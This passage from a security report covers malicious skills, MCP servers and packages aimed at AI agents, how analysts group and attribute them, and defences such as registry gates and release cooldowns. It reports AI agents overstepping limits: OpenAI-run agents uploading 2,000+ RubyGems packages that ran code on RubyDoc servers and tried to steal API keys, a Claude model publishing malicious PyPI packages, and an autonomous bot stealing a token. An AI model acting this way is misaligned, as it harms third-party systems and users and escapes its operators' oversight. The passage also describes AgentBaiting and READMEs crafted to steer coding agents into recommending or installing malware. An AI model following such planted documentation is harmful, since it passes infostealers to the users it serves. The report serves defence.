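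VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) approaches the campaign through one ClawHub account, hightower6eu. By early February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from that account and judged them all malicious. Its report gives the same hashes as Koi's for the Windows program and the Mac infostealer, so the two companies were looking at the same operation.

### From 341 to 1,184

Reports on ClawHavoc give very different totals:

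| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Koi | 341 | The 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| February 5 | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | ClawHub's history, including skills it had removed |
| February 16 | Koi | 824 | Koi's continuing scans, as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 skills |

Part of the increase from 341 to 1,184 is real growth. Antiy counted 386 malicious skills uploaded by seven accounts on January 31 alone, 354 of them by hightower6eu. Most of the rest of the increase probably comes from how the skills were counted. A count of the registry's history includes skills that were no longer available, and it can grow again when attackers re-upload removed skills. Koi's later total is lower than Antiy's earlier one, which suggests that the two measured different things.

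Antiy also counted more kinds of attack, including a Polymarket tool with a backdoor and a weather skill that steals credentials, both of which Koi had kept out of ClawHavoc. The 1,184 is therefore a count of malicious skills found on ClawHub and shouldn't be used as the size of one operation. Antiy attributes the skills to 12 accounts and writes that the relationships among the uploaders need further analysis.

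Two of the 12 accounts published 1,067 of the skills, or 90%, while five accounts published two each. Those ten skills hardly affect the total, but it matters a good deal to the five publishers whether they are counted as part of the operation.

### One publisher behind 54.1% of a sample

Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration in other registries. They attribute 85 of their 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%) to a single actor, who used a template to make skills that imitated well-known brands. Even if the other 72 each had a different publisher, the whole set would represent only 73 operations, and the true number may be far lower.

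This affects what the sample can show about attackers in general. Liu and colleagues describe two main strategies, stealing data and manipulating the agent, and report that skills combine them less often than expected by chance. They used Fisher's exact test, which treats each skill as a separate observation, but 85 skills from one template are closer to one observation. The pattern may be real, but it may largely reflect one publisher's habits. Repeating the test with one skill per operation would help settle this.

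Counting operations isn't always better than counting individual skills. A user can install any of the 85 skills, so a registry has to find and remove them all. The template makes the remaining copies easier to recognise.

### Finding what scanners missed

Grouping helps mainly because a link to other artifacts can expose one that looks harmless by itself. hightower6eu's "Yahoo Finance" skill contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. VirusTotal's language model detected its instruction to download and run an outside program. An analyst without such a model could still have identified the skill through its publisher, because VirusTotal had found every other skill it analysed from that account to be malicious.

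A shared domain can also link malicious artifacts to one operation. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) describes 77 counterfeit extensions in Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors. All of them contacted the same domain, but only 19 collected identifying data from the user's Git projects and automated build systems. A search for the domain would have found all 77, including the 58 that a scanner looking for this data theft could have missed.

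Links between artifacts can also remain useful long after the first discovery. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found new skills still using the ClawHavoc server more than three months after its exposure, including two that one account published on May 17, 2026. ClawHub could have checked new submissions for the known address, though a plain text search might not have been enough. The address was encoded in the commands that Koi published, and in many skills the command was on another website, so a useful check has to decode the text and follow URLs.

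The parts of an operation that are hard to replace usually make the best search terms. CloudSEK describes a campaign of forty npm packages that impersonated other packages and are no longer in the registry. Their removal didn't affect the infostealer (a single program on GitHub) or the public file host that received the stolen data. The attackers could publish another forty packages that use the same program, and an analyst who watches for that program may find them quickly.

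A search like this finds suspicious artifacts, but analysts still need to examine each one. For example, several legitimate packages may use the same public file host.

### Merging strangers by mistake

Groups can grow through chains of links. Artifact A shares a domain with B, B shares some code with C, and C has the same fake stars as D, so all four end up in one operation although A and D have nothing in common. If each link has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%. One false link can also merge two large, correct groups.

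Merging separate operations by mistake makes an operation look bigger and more versatile than it is. It can also mislead defenders who expect the next attack to resemble the last one. The harm is greater if someone then names the people responsible, because evidence about one group is used against another. Analysts can limit the damage by publishing the reason for each link, so that others can remove a doubtful link and see what remains. For example, the connection between MIOU and the April campaign rests on the shared build, so it would hold without the StealC label.

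### Honest accounts in malicious groups

An account that distributed malware may belong to a victim. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use 4,837 Stolen GitHub Accounts to Target 61,764 Repositories*, reports on a campaign that used stolen accounts to steal developers' passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. An analyst who assumed that every account belonged to the attackers would have wrongly accused up to 4,837 victims. Blocking everything those victims had published could also have broken software that depends on their work.

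Attackers can also take over a project's releases. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how a leaked key that nobody had revoked led to the theft of GitHub tokens and then to a malicious release on PyPI. Because the release came through the project's own publishing system, the publisher's identity was correct but did not show who wrote the payload.

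Sources disagree on whether the attackers behind ClawHavoc hijacked the accounts they used or created them. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) calls the 12 accounts "compromised", while Antiy writes that the attackers registered as ClawHub developers themselves. Antiy's version is more plausible for hightower6eu. That account uploaded 354 malicious skills in one day, and VirusTotal found nothing harmless among the 314 it analysed, whereas a hijacked account would probably have some older, legitimate work. The accounts with only two malicious skills are harder to judge from these numbers.

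The account's history usually helps identify a hijacking. Years of ordinary work followed by a sudden change in what or how the account publishes suggest one, as does a legitimate repository with one malicious commit, like the 20 that AIR found among its 487. The analyst should then limit the link to what the account published after the change, and try to reach the owner another way, since the attacker may still be reading messages sent to the account.

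## Attributing an operation to an adversary

Once analysts have grouped artifacts into one operation, they often want to know who runs it. They usually state the answer in a single sentence, such as "North Korean hackers published this package", which makes three claims that each need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These artifacts share an operator | Keys, servers or private malware that strangers would be unlikely to share | Someone sells the malware, or runs servers for several customers |
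| This operator is a known group | Traits of the group's earlier attacks that others can't easily copy | The operator is a copycat, or analysts misattributed the earlier attacks |
| This group serves a state or a criminal market | Payments, seized computers, intercepted messages, court records, or advertisements for stolen data | The analyst guessed from the victims, the language or the time zone |

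Each claim depends on the one above it, so the uncertainty builds up. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that some artifacts share an operator. If they do, the analyst is 80% sure that the operator is a certain group, and if so, 90% sure that the group works for a government. The probability that all three claims are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%.

An artifact rarely contains evidence of whom its publisher works for. A security company that examines packages usually relies on earlier work by governments or other companies to identify a group's sponsor. If it matches the operation to the wrong group, it will probably name the wrong sponsor too.

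Many analysts grade their confidence as low, moderate or high. The grade describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the conclusion is. An analyst can think a conclusion likely but have low confidence in it because it rests on one unconfirmed report. Companies that write about malicious packages often give no grade and use phrases like "linked to" or "consistent with" instead. These phrases have no fixed meaning, so readers have to look at the evidence.

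### SmartLoader, from one fake server to 7,600 repositories

SmartLoader is malware that installs other malware. According to Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), it first appeared in early 2024 and previously reached people looking for pirated software.

In February 2026, Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a malicious copy of an MCP server that gives assistants access to sleep and health data from the Oura smart ring. The attackers published the copy on GitHub and got it into public registries, including MCP Market. The copy's source code matched the original's. The payload was an extra file in the download, resource.txt, which held a heavily obfuscated script for LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code. The script created scheduled tasks with names like those of Realtek audio drivers to keep itself running, then installed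 the infostealer StealC.

FakeGit, the operation behind about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, uses much the same method. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes one of the operation's more than 800 fake skills and MCP servers. This one was advertised as having 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but the download contained no server. It had only three files: a one-line launcher, a renamed Lua interpreter, and a Lua script of about 300 KB named like an icon. In other samples, such scripts led to the infostealer StealC.

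FakeGit's repositories also appeared more than 600 times in public registries, including Glama, LobeHub, MCP.so and MCP Market. Some registries reproduced the attackers' installation instructions along with the malicious link. Island couldn't determine whether the attackers had submitted these entries or the registries had collected them automatically.

Island also measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, an average of roughly 70,000 each. The most popular repository among its published examples has 90 stars, so automated traffic probably accounts for many of the downloads.

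### Whether shared malware shows a shared operator

The fake Oura server and the FakeGit packages both hide a Lua script in a file that looks like text, run it with a renamed copy of a legitimate program, fetch later stages from GitHub and finally install StealC. That is good evidence that both use the same malware, SmartLoader. It suggests that the same people run both only if SmartLoader's developers keep it to themselves. If they sell it, or install other criminals' malware for a fee, the Oura attackers and FakeGit's operators could be separate customers. The use of StealC in both is weak evidence of a shared operator, since anyone can buy it.

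Straiker uses "SmartLoader" as the name of both the malware and the group, so everyone who uses the malware belongs to the group by definition. Island calls the malware SmartLoader and the operation FakeGit, which leaves open whether everyone who uses the malware belongs to one group. Island doesn't name a group or country.

FakeGit's size makes attribution harder. Its 7,600 repositories came from about 6,600 GitHub profiles, so few share an account. The repositories may be the work of one team with good automation, or of many distributors who received the same kit.

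Some FakeGit samples find their command server by reading a value from a smart contract, a small program stored on the Polygon blockchain. Normally, only someone with a particular private key can change such a value. Checking whether the malware in the Oura server reads the same contract would help with attribution. If it does, whoever holds the key could redirect both sets of infected machines. Two unrelated groups would then be very unlikely, although one supplier could still be running the servers for its customers.

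Straiker also suggests "possible links to China", but the evidence is thin. It rests largely on one GitHub account, which Straiker believes belongs to the main operator in China. That account published a clean copy of the Oura server. The malicious version appeared later under a different account and listed several contributors but not the original author. Straiker calls this omission "the smoking gun", because an honest copy would credit the author.

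The contributor list could have a more innocent explanation, since an attacker who copies a project's history also copies its contributors. If the clean copy's history didn't include the original author, the malicious copy's wouldn't either. Straiker has other reasons for suspicion, including that the accounts were created recently and had similar activity. Still, the people behind the clean copies may have had nothing to do with the attack, and it would be unfair to treat them as criminals on this evidence. Even if the main operator lives in China, that wouldn't show any connection to the Chinese government.

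### AgentBaiting

An agent can find a FakeGit repository without the attacker sending anyone a link. The user asks for a new ability, and the agent searches the web, finds the repository and treats its README as ordinary documentation. It then passes the attacker's instructions to the user. Island calls this AgentBaiting.

In its test, Island asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. Claude recommended a harmless skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative, and repeated that skill's instructions to download a program and click "Run anyway" if a security warning appeared. In other runs, Claude noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both put a malicious repository first.

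Island doesn't give the number of runs, and its prompts asked for things that FakeGit offered. The tests therefore show that agents can pass on malicious repositories, but not how often they do so in normal use. In these examples a person still had to run the download, though an agent with permission to install software could run it itself.

AgentBaiting works without hidden instructions. The README contains instructions to download and run a program, as many legitimate READMEs do, so a scanner that looks for attempts to manipulate a model may find nothing. The lack of hidden instructions also makes it hard to judge whether the attackers meant to target agents. Island writes that the attackers behind FakeGit built their AI-themed bait around discovery by agents, but also describes the method as developed to deceive people. The attackers may have been following the demand for AI tools, and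 agents then read the same pages as everyone else.

### PromptMink and Famous Chollima

In the PromptMink campaign, a Claude-based coding agent added a malicious package to a trading project. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) goes further than Island and attributes the campaign to a named group, Famous Chollima. According to The Hacker News (2026), this North Korean group is behind the Contagious Interview campaign and a fraudulent IT worker scheme. Its members hold fake job interviews in which they give programmers "coding tests" that contain malware.

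The evidence that one operator runs PromptMink is strong. The campaign's bait packages perform a cryptocurrency task and contain no malware, but they import a second package that contains it. On October 7, 2025, npm removed one of the malicious packages, @hash-validator/v2. The same day, the attackers published identical code as @validate-sdk/v2, gave it the old package's last version number, and then released a new version of the bait that imported it. Only someone who controlled the bait package could have released that version. Pezo counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

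The evidence that this operator is Famous Chollima is less direct. Pezo lists four clues:

| Clue | How distinctive it is |
|---|---|
| Command servers on vercel.app | Weak, because Vercel hosts sites for a huge number of customers |
| Targets in cryptocurrency and blockchain development | Weak, because many thieves want cryptocurrency |
| Web addresses such as /api/validate/files for receiving stolen data | Moderate if the group's earlier malware used them, though the names are plain enough for others to choose |
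| Months of work on a single package | Fairly weak, because other patient attackers exist |

He also points to overlaps with two earlier campaigns, Contagious Trader and WebSocket Stealer, that researchers attribute to North Korea. One used Rust, as PromptMink later did, and the other began packing its code into large executable files. These techniques are less common in npm malware, so they help somewhat with attribution. But if analysts relied on similar clues to attribute the earlier campaigns, an error in those attributions would carry over to PromptMink.

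One piece of evidence against the attribution is that PromptMink's malware doesn't descend from BeaverTail, InvisibleFerret or OtterCookie, the three best-known malware families from North Korean operations. Pezo thinks the attackers generated it from scratch with a language model. He argues that they are nevertheless the same people, and that they repeat the mistake of publishing readable versions of their code. But all three of his examples of this mistake come from PromptMink, so they connect its packages to one another and not to the group's earlier work.

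A group can write new malware, and language models have made that easier, so the lack of resemblance to the group's known malware is only mild evidence against the attribution. Famous Chollima is a plausible culprit and probably the best guess. Pezo's claim that the indicators "strongly suggest" the group is stronger than these clues justify, though ReversingLabs may have unpublished evidence.

News reports make it less clear which group this is. The Hacker News gives Shifty Corsair as another name for Famous Chollima, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* gives APT37 and Reaper. CrowdStrike, the security company that uses "Chollima" in its names for North Korean groups, calls APT37 Ricochet Chollima, so the magazine has probably mixed up two groups. An analyst who relied on the article could search for the wrong group's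 servers.

### Documentation written for coding assistants

PromptMink's packages have long READMEs that praise how well the packages work, apparently to persuade coding agents to use them. According to Pezo, the attackers make the documentation believable so that the model accepts its claims, and they tailor it to the kind of project the agent is likely to be working on. The attackers also moved the payload into compiled files, which a language model can't easily read.

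Attackers can test their deception on the same coding assistant their target uses, which they can't do with a programmer at the target company. They can give the assistant a realistic task, see whether it chooses their package, and rewrite the README until it does.

Pezo found two cases in which agents used the bait. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that the package @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. In February, Claude Opus co-authored the commit that added the same package to the trading project.

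Pezo also writes that the packages have deceived coding agents more successfully than humans. Two cases can't establish that, and agents' choices are easier to find than programmers' choices. Zora described its work in public, and the commit named Claude as co-author. A programmer who installed the package on a private project would have left no public trace. There is much clearer evidence that the attackers used a language model to write the documentation, because one README still contains the model's question about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit".

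### Microsoft's more guarded wording

In February 2026, Microsoft described a similar attack on programmers without naming a group. The attackers had published repositories that looked like web projects or technical tests for job applicants. A victim could trigger the malware by opening the project in Visual Studio Code and marking it as trusted, or by starting its development server or backend. In each case, the malware downloaded more code from the attackers and ran it in memory, which let them browse and copy the victim's files.

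Microsoft wrote that the activity "aligns with a broader cluster of threats that use job-themed lures". In that statement, Microsoft says the attack resembles others but doesn't claim that the same people carried them out or identify the attackers.

Several of Pezo's clues would also fit this case. The attackers hosted code on Vercel, and some of their addresses contained cryptocurrency terms such as "web3" and "price-oracle". Fake job tests are also the method Famous Chollima is best known for. The group may be responsible, but a method becomes less distinctive once researchers have published detailed descriptions of it, since other criminals read them too.

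Microsoft's customers lost little by not learning the attackers' name, because they received the attackers' domains and IP addresses, along with searches to detect the malware's behaviour on their own machines.

### A group's name in the source code

Malware sometimes contains the name of a group. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to tamper with the official GitHub tools for running Trivy, a popular security scanner. They redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of one tool to an infostealer, so projects that used those labels received the malware. The infostealer's source code contained the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", which refers to a criminal group known for data theft and extortion.

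A group's name in malware source code does not prove that the group wrote it. Another criminal could have added the name to mislead investigators, which analysts call a false flag, or reused the group's code without removing the name. Socket, quoted in the news digest *2026-03-21 AI创业新闻* (2026), warned that the TeamPCP label "could be a false flag" but considered it plausible because the malware overlapped technically with TeamPCP's earlier tools. Most of the credentials the malware looked for also fitted the group's habits, though its heavy targeting of wallets and keys for the cryptocurrency Solana was less typical.

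This wording carefully separates the label, which is almost no evidence on its own, from the technical overlap, which is harder to fake. To reproduce that overlap, an impostor would have needed TeamPCP's earlier code or a detailed analysis of it.

Attribution can also go wrong when one attack enables another. Weeks before the March attack on Trivy, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the project. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, said its incomplete clean-up after that theft made the March attack possible. This connection doesn't establish that TeamPCP ran the bot, because stolen credentials can change hands.

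### Packages published by AI agents

Some malicious packages have no human author. On May 11 and 12, 2026, someone uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the main package collection for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages.

The packages exploited RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. A package can include a settings file that makes the site run the package's own scripts during the build. The uploaders used this to run code on the site's servers and collect information from British local government websites. Anyone could have read that information in a browser, and security companies were puzzled about the purpose.

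Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the uploads to agents that OpenAI was running internally. They worked from the public packages and had no access to OpenAI's logs. Their evidence has three main parts.

A detector of AI-generated text classified the packages that Kitts and colleagues tested as entirely AI-written. They acknowledge that this suggests agents were at work but does not show whose agents they were. The criminals behind PromptMink also had a language model write their code.

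Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. The label is self-applied, like TeamPCP's, and a prankster could have added it.

The packages also resembled the work of agents that had taken over a German wiki in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own, and Willison (2026) finds this resemblance the most convincing part of the evidence. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that agents returning to RubyGems in June accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. It also reports that, in all, 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a service that fetches web pages and converts them to text, which the wiki agents had used heavily.

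Imitation doesn't easily explain the 49 shared files, because the researchers' report on the wiki didn't come out until September. But those files connect the wiki only to the 83 packages uploaded in June. The May uploads accessed different files of a similar kind. The case for attributing the 2,000 packages that caused the trouble therefore relied more on similar methods and the "oai" label, and it was good but not conclusive.

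OpenAI then largely settled who ran the agents. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". A company has little reason to admit this falsely, so the statement is better evidence of who ran the agents than anything in the packages.

The assignment may have been "benign", but not everything the agents did was. According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a previously unknown flaw, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they succeeded. RubyGems didn't publish its advisory on the flaw until July. One agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler" in a comment. The statement Muncaster quotes doesn't mention the keys.

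The usual attribution categories, which sort operators by the state or criminal market they serve, fit this case badly. OpenAI was the operator, since it ran the agents, but there is no sign that anyone there wanted to attack RubyGems. It is more useful to identify who could stop the agents and who has their logs, which in both cases is OpenAI.

Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and didn't contact RubyGems. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company also stayed quiet for weeks about the earlier wiki incident.

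Anthropic has disclosed a case involving its own model. Vuksan writes that a Claude model published malicious packages on PyPI, and that this worries Anthropic more than any other incident in which Claude models reached outside systems. Anthropic ran the model and made the attribution itself, so outsiders didn't have to infer it from names and coding style.

Analysts should also distinguish the model from the operator. Evidence that Claude or GPT wrote a malicious package doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI ran the agent, because millions of other people use the same models. The RubyGems uploads pointed to OpenAI because they resembled the work of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own.

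### What attribution adds to a decision to block

To block a single malicious artifact, a defender only needs to know that it is malicious. The fake Databricks server contained a disguised program and no server. That is enough reason to reject it, whether its publisher lives in China or elsewhere. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026) recorded one of the "oai" packages as malicious on July 7, 2026, two months before Kitts and colleagues published their findings. Anyone whose tools used that record could block the package without knowing that OpenAI's agents had made it.

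Other decisions need more:

| Decision | What the defender needs to know |
|---|---|
| Block one artifact | That it is malicious |
| Block an operator's other artifacts, including harmless-looking ones | That they share an operator |
| Look for a group's other methods of attack | Which group it probably is |
| Check whether a payment or a contract breaks sanctions | Whom the group works for |
| Get the activity stopped at its source | Who runs it, and whether they will respond |

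PromptMink's bait packages show why it helps to know that artifacts share an operator. A defender who blocked only the payload package would have to start again when the attackers replaced it. Blocking the bait as well avoids this. To do that, the defender needs to know that the same people control both packages, but not that they are North Korean.

Attributing an operation to Famous Chollima becomes useful after an infection, or at a company the group is likely to target. A cryptocurrency firm that finds PromptMink on a programmer's computer has reason to check whether any staff recently completed a coding test for a stranger, and whether its remote contractors are who they claim to be. These checks take little effort, so a moderately confident attribution is enough to justify them. But refusing to pay a contractor or reporting one to the police requires evidence about that person.

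Attribution can also make a blocking decision worse. A company that read about SmartLoader's possible links to China and blocked packages from Chinese developers would reject many legitimate packages and still admit FakeGit's repositories under other identities. A rule against package names containing "oai" would have missed most of the RubyGems uploads, since only hundreds of the more than 2,000 names contained that string.

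A respected name can also mislead, by making a package seem safer than it is. Knowing who published the RubyGems packages didn't change what their code did, so learning that they came from OpenAI's agents, and that the agents' tasks were benign, was not enough to conclude that they were safe to install.

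## Applying the intelligence when an agent connects

A verdict protects a user only if something acts on it before the artifact runs. Normally the analyst reports the artifact to the registry, which removes it. The analyst also publishes a record that security companies copy into their own databases. Software on the user's side can then check each artifact against these records before an agent starts it, and allow the connection, hold it for review or block it.

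### From report to removal

Removal protects people who have no gate, so an analyst should request it straight away. For an MCP server, this may mean contacting several organisations, because the official MCP Registry holds only descriptions of servers, while the code sits on npm, PyPI or another host. If the registry deletes its entry but npm keeps the package, anyone who knows the package's name can still install it.

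Other catalogues copy entries from the official MCP Registry and are expected to fetch new data about once an hour. The registry marks a removed server as "deleted". Catalogues are advised to keep this status up to date, but can choose whether to drop the server. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a member of the team behind the package collection NuGet worried that a slow catalogue could keep offering a malicious server. A maintainer replied that deleting malicious code was up to npm, PyPI and the other hosts, but agreed that the project probably needed some central mechanism as well.

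Removal also leaves installed copies in place, as with postmark-mcp. A gate on the user's machine can stop those copies the next time they start if it has a matching record.

### What a shared record can describe

Public records come in several formats, most of them designed before agents existed. OSV identifies a package by its collection, name and affected versions, or source code by its Git commits. STIX, a format from the standards body OASIS, describes indicators such as hashes, domains and accounts, and can link them to an operation or an adversary. YARA rules are search patterns for text or bytes in a file. An analyst could write one that matches any SKILL.md containing both a thief's email address and the words "without telling the user".

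Security companies also sell private feeds in their own formats. PolicyLayer, for example, contacts each live remote server every hour without logging in and rescans it if its tools have changed.

| Carrier | Can it describe a hostile instruction? | Can it describe a remote server? |
|---|---|---|
| OSV record | Only by marking the whole package version or commit as malicious | Poorly, since the user sees no package or commit |
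| STIX object | As a file hash, or with a YARA rule attached | Yes, by domain or web address |
| YARA rule | Yes, until the attacker rewords it | Only if someone saves its tool descriptions to a file |
| Private feed | Yes, if the seller records it | Yes, if the seller monitors the server |

A hostile instruction on a remote server is the hardest threat to describe in a rule, because the operator can reword it at any time and a rule based on the wording soon stops matching. Blocking the server's domain works for longer, but it also blocks any legitimate servers on that domain.

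The official registry's format lets other catalogues attach scan results to a server's entry. The sample entry in its documentation includes the date of a scan and the number of vulnerabilities found, which is zero. It doesn't include a hash of the scanned files or a verdict on whether the server is malicious, though a catalogue could add both. A gate that approved any server with zero reported vulnerabilities would probably have let postmark-mcp through.

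### One request at the gate

Suppose that on September 20, 2025, an agent had asked to start postmark-mcp from npm, with a command that named no version. The malicious version was three days old, and the public record of it was still six days away. A gate would handle the request like this:

1. It works out what the command would run. The newest version was 1.0.16, so the gate downloads that archive without running it. It notes the publisher's npm account, the source, the version and the archive's hash.
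2. It looks these up. It searches OSV for the package and version, and malware databases for the hash. On September 20 it finds no public record. (A customer of Koi might have had a warning, since Koi says its software had already flagged the version.)
3. It compares the request with the organisation's approved list. If the list contained Postmark's official server from GitHub, this package would have a similar name but a different publisher and source, so it wouldn't match.
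4. It applies the organisation's rule for unknown artifacts. A default-allow gate starts the server, and the user's email begins to leak. A default-deny gate holds the request, and a reviewer who compares the package with Postmark's own code has a good chance of noticing the added line.

From September 26, the second step would have produced a match, and both kinds of gate would have blocked the package.

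The gate must then run the same archive it checked, because a second download could deliver different files. If the host fetches packages at every launch, the gate must repeat the check each time. A remote server has no archive to hash, so the gate can compare only the address, the operator's domain and the tool definitions.

### Names, forks, mirrors and clones

A gate can fail to match an artifact to its existing record. Names are the least reliable way to match, because one artifact can have several. For example, SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* shows the official entry for the company's own server, named io.github.safedep/vet-mcp. The source repository is safedep/vet, and a user can give the server any name in the host's configuration file.

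Two artifacts can also share a name. The malicious postmark-mcp had the same name as Postmark's official server on GitHub, so a rule that blocks the name alone would block both. Allowing an artifact by name alone is a worse mistake. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes software that finds tools by name in public registries or on the local machine. An attacker who publishes a tool under a familiar name may get such software to load it.

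A fork copies a repository's files to a new address. A gate that blocks only the original address would miss all 413 forks in AIR's investigation, while one that checks file hashes would catch them until someone edits the files.

A mirror that hosts a copy of a package may repack it, and different timestamps inside the archive are enough to change the hash. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub avoids this by packing every skill with fixed timestamps and compression before hashing it. But the bundle also contains a file with the publisher's details and the version history, so the same skill from another account should get a different hash. ClawHub would scan that copy as a new skill, but a gate that relied on a list of known bundle hashes would miss it. Hashing each file separately solves this problem.

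Clones are the most awkward case because they can start out identical to something the organisation has approved. The copied Paperclip skills that Zenity investigated contained no payload when they first appeared on the registry. Approving those files at the gate because their hashes matched the originals would have been correct, but the approval shouldn't carry over to the next version from the same account.

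A single match with a known malicious file or domain is enough reason to hold a request for an artifact, but approving the artifact should require its publisher, source, version and hash all to match.

### Exposure time

Exposure is the time from an artifact's publication until the user's software blocks it. It includes the time analysts take to reach a verdict and the time the verdict takes to get to the user's software.

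Suppose analysts find a malicious release after six hours and publish a record two hours later. A security company copies the record within an hour, and the user's gate downloads that company's list once a day. Exposure could last up to 6 + 2 + 1 + 24 = 33 hours, most of it spent waiting for the gate's next download. If the gate downloaded the list hourly, the maximum would be 10 hours.

CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* (2026) notes that some clients fetch tool definitions again before each tool call, so a poisoned description on a remote server may reach the agent within seconds.

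Most published figures count only the time until removal or a public warning, so they understate exposure. These times are short for well-known packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, poisoned versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages were live for roughly two hours in September 2025. Together, these packages are downloaded over 2 billion times a week, which averages about 24 million downloads every two hours, though many of the downloads during the attack would have been of older, harmless versions.

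Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the malicious Axios and LiteLLM releases of March 2026 also disappeared within hours. Malicious skills have lasted longer. Zenity's cloned skills stayed up for 22 days after the payload arrived, and even scanning at the registry hasn't solved the problem.

### What a waiting period prevents

If analysts usually find malicious releases quickly, users can avoid many of them with a cooldown, which means refusing any release less than a few days old. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks. Eight of them had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped them.

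The next table shows how much exposure would have remained in some of the cases above if a waiting period had applied to each. Exposure runs from the release of the malicious content to its removal or first public record.

| Attack | Time to removal or record | Left after a three-day wait | Left after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | None | None |
| postmark-mcp | 9 days | 6 days | 2 days |
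| Zenity's cloned skills | 22 days | 19 days | 15 days |
| XZ Utils | About 5 weeks | About 32 days | About 28 days |

Woodruff's eight out of ten is probably too optimistic for agent artifacts. Reviews like his cover attacks that someone found and many people wrote about. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, daniakash surveyed 21 incidents and acknowledges picking the ones developers were most likely to have heard of. Famous attacks tend to involve popular packages, which many companies watch, while an obscure MCP server may have no one watching it.

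The wait must also restart whenever the content changes. Zenity's cloned skills appeared on the registry by July 5 and received their payload on July 11. A seven-day wait counted from the first listing would have ended on July 12, a day after the payload arrived. The Trivy attackers redirected existing version labels to malware, so the versions looked old enough to trust. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, which closes a similar gap.

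Waiting periods for updates are becoming more common. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, and found that 135 adopted its optional waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the adopters that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. Many adopters were responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files, so they may often have accepted seven days as a default without considering how long malicious releases take to detect.

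In July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing a new package version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The delay applies only to Dependabot's own proposals, so it wouldn't stop a host from fetching a new version of an MCP server at launch. A cooldown setting in the package installer is closer to what agents need, and Datadog Security Labs notes that npm has had one since February 2026.

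### What a waiting period costs

A waiting period also delays security fixes. When the official Python SDK for MCP was fixed in September 2026, a strict seven-day wait would have left users open to credential theft for another week, when the flaw was already public.

Suppose a company installs five releases a year that fix urgent flaws. A seven-day wait adds 35 days a year on which attackers know about a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% on each of those days, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^35, or about 30%. With a three-day wait it is about 14%. If the company would otherwise install a malicious release only once in ten years, either wait does more harm than good. (The numbers are invented, and a flaw that attackers rarely exploit would reverse the result.)

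A cooldown can exempt urgent fixes, as Dependabot's does by opening security updates immediately. insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns* that a malicious maintainer could exploit this exemption by registering a CVE for a flaw in an earlier version, so that users rush to install the new one. This weakness seems real but fairly manageable, because urgent fixes are a small enough share of releases that an organisation can have someone compare each one with the previous version before installing it.

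Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by ReversingLabs, would decide case by case, based on what a dependency can reach and how much harm a compromise would do. A known flaw is probably the greater danger for a server that many strangers can contact, while a malicious update may be the greater danger for one that only its owner uses but that holds the owner's passwords.

A deeper problem with cooldowns is that a release can turn seven days old without anyone having examined it. Willison calls cooldowns probably the best current defence, but says they rest on the hope that someone else will spot the attack. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the same criticism, though Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases.

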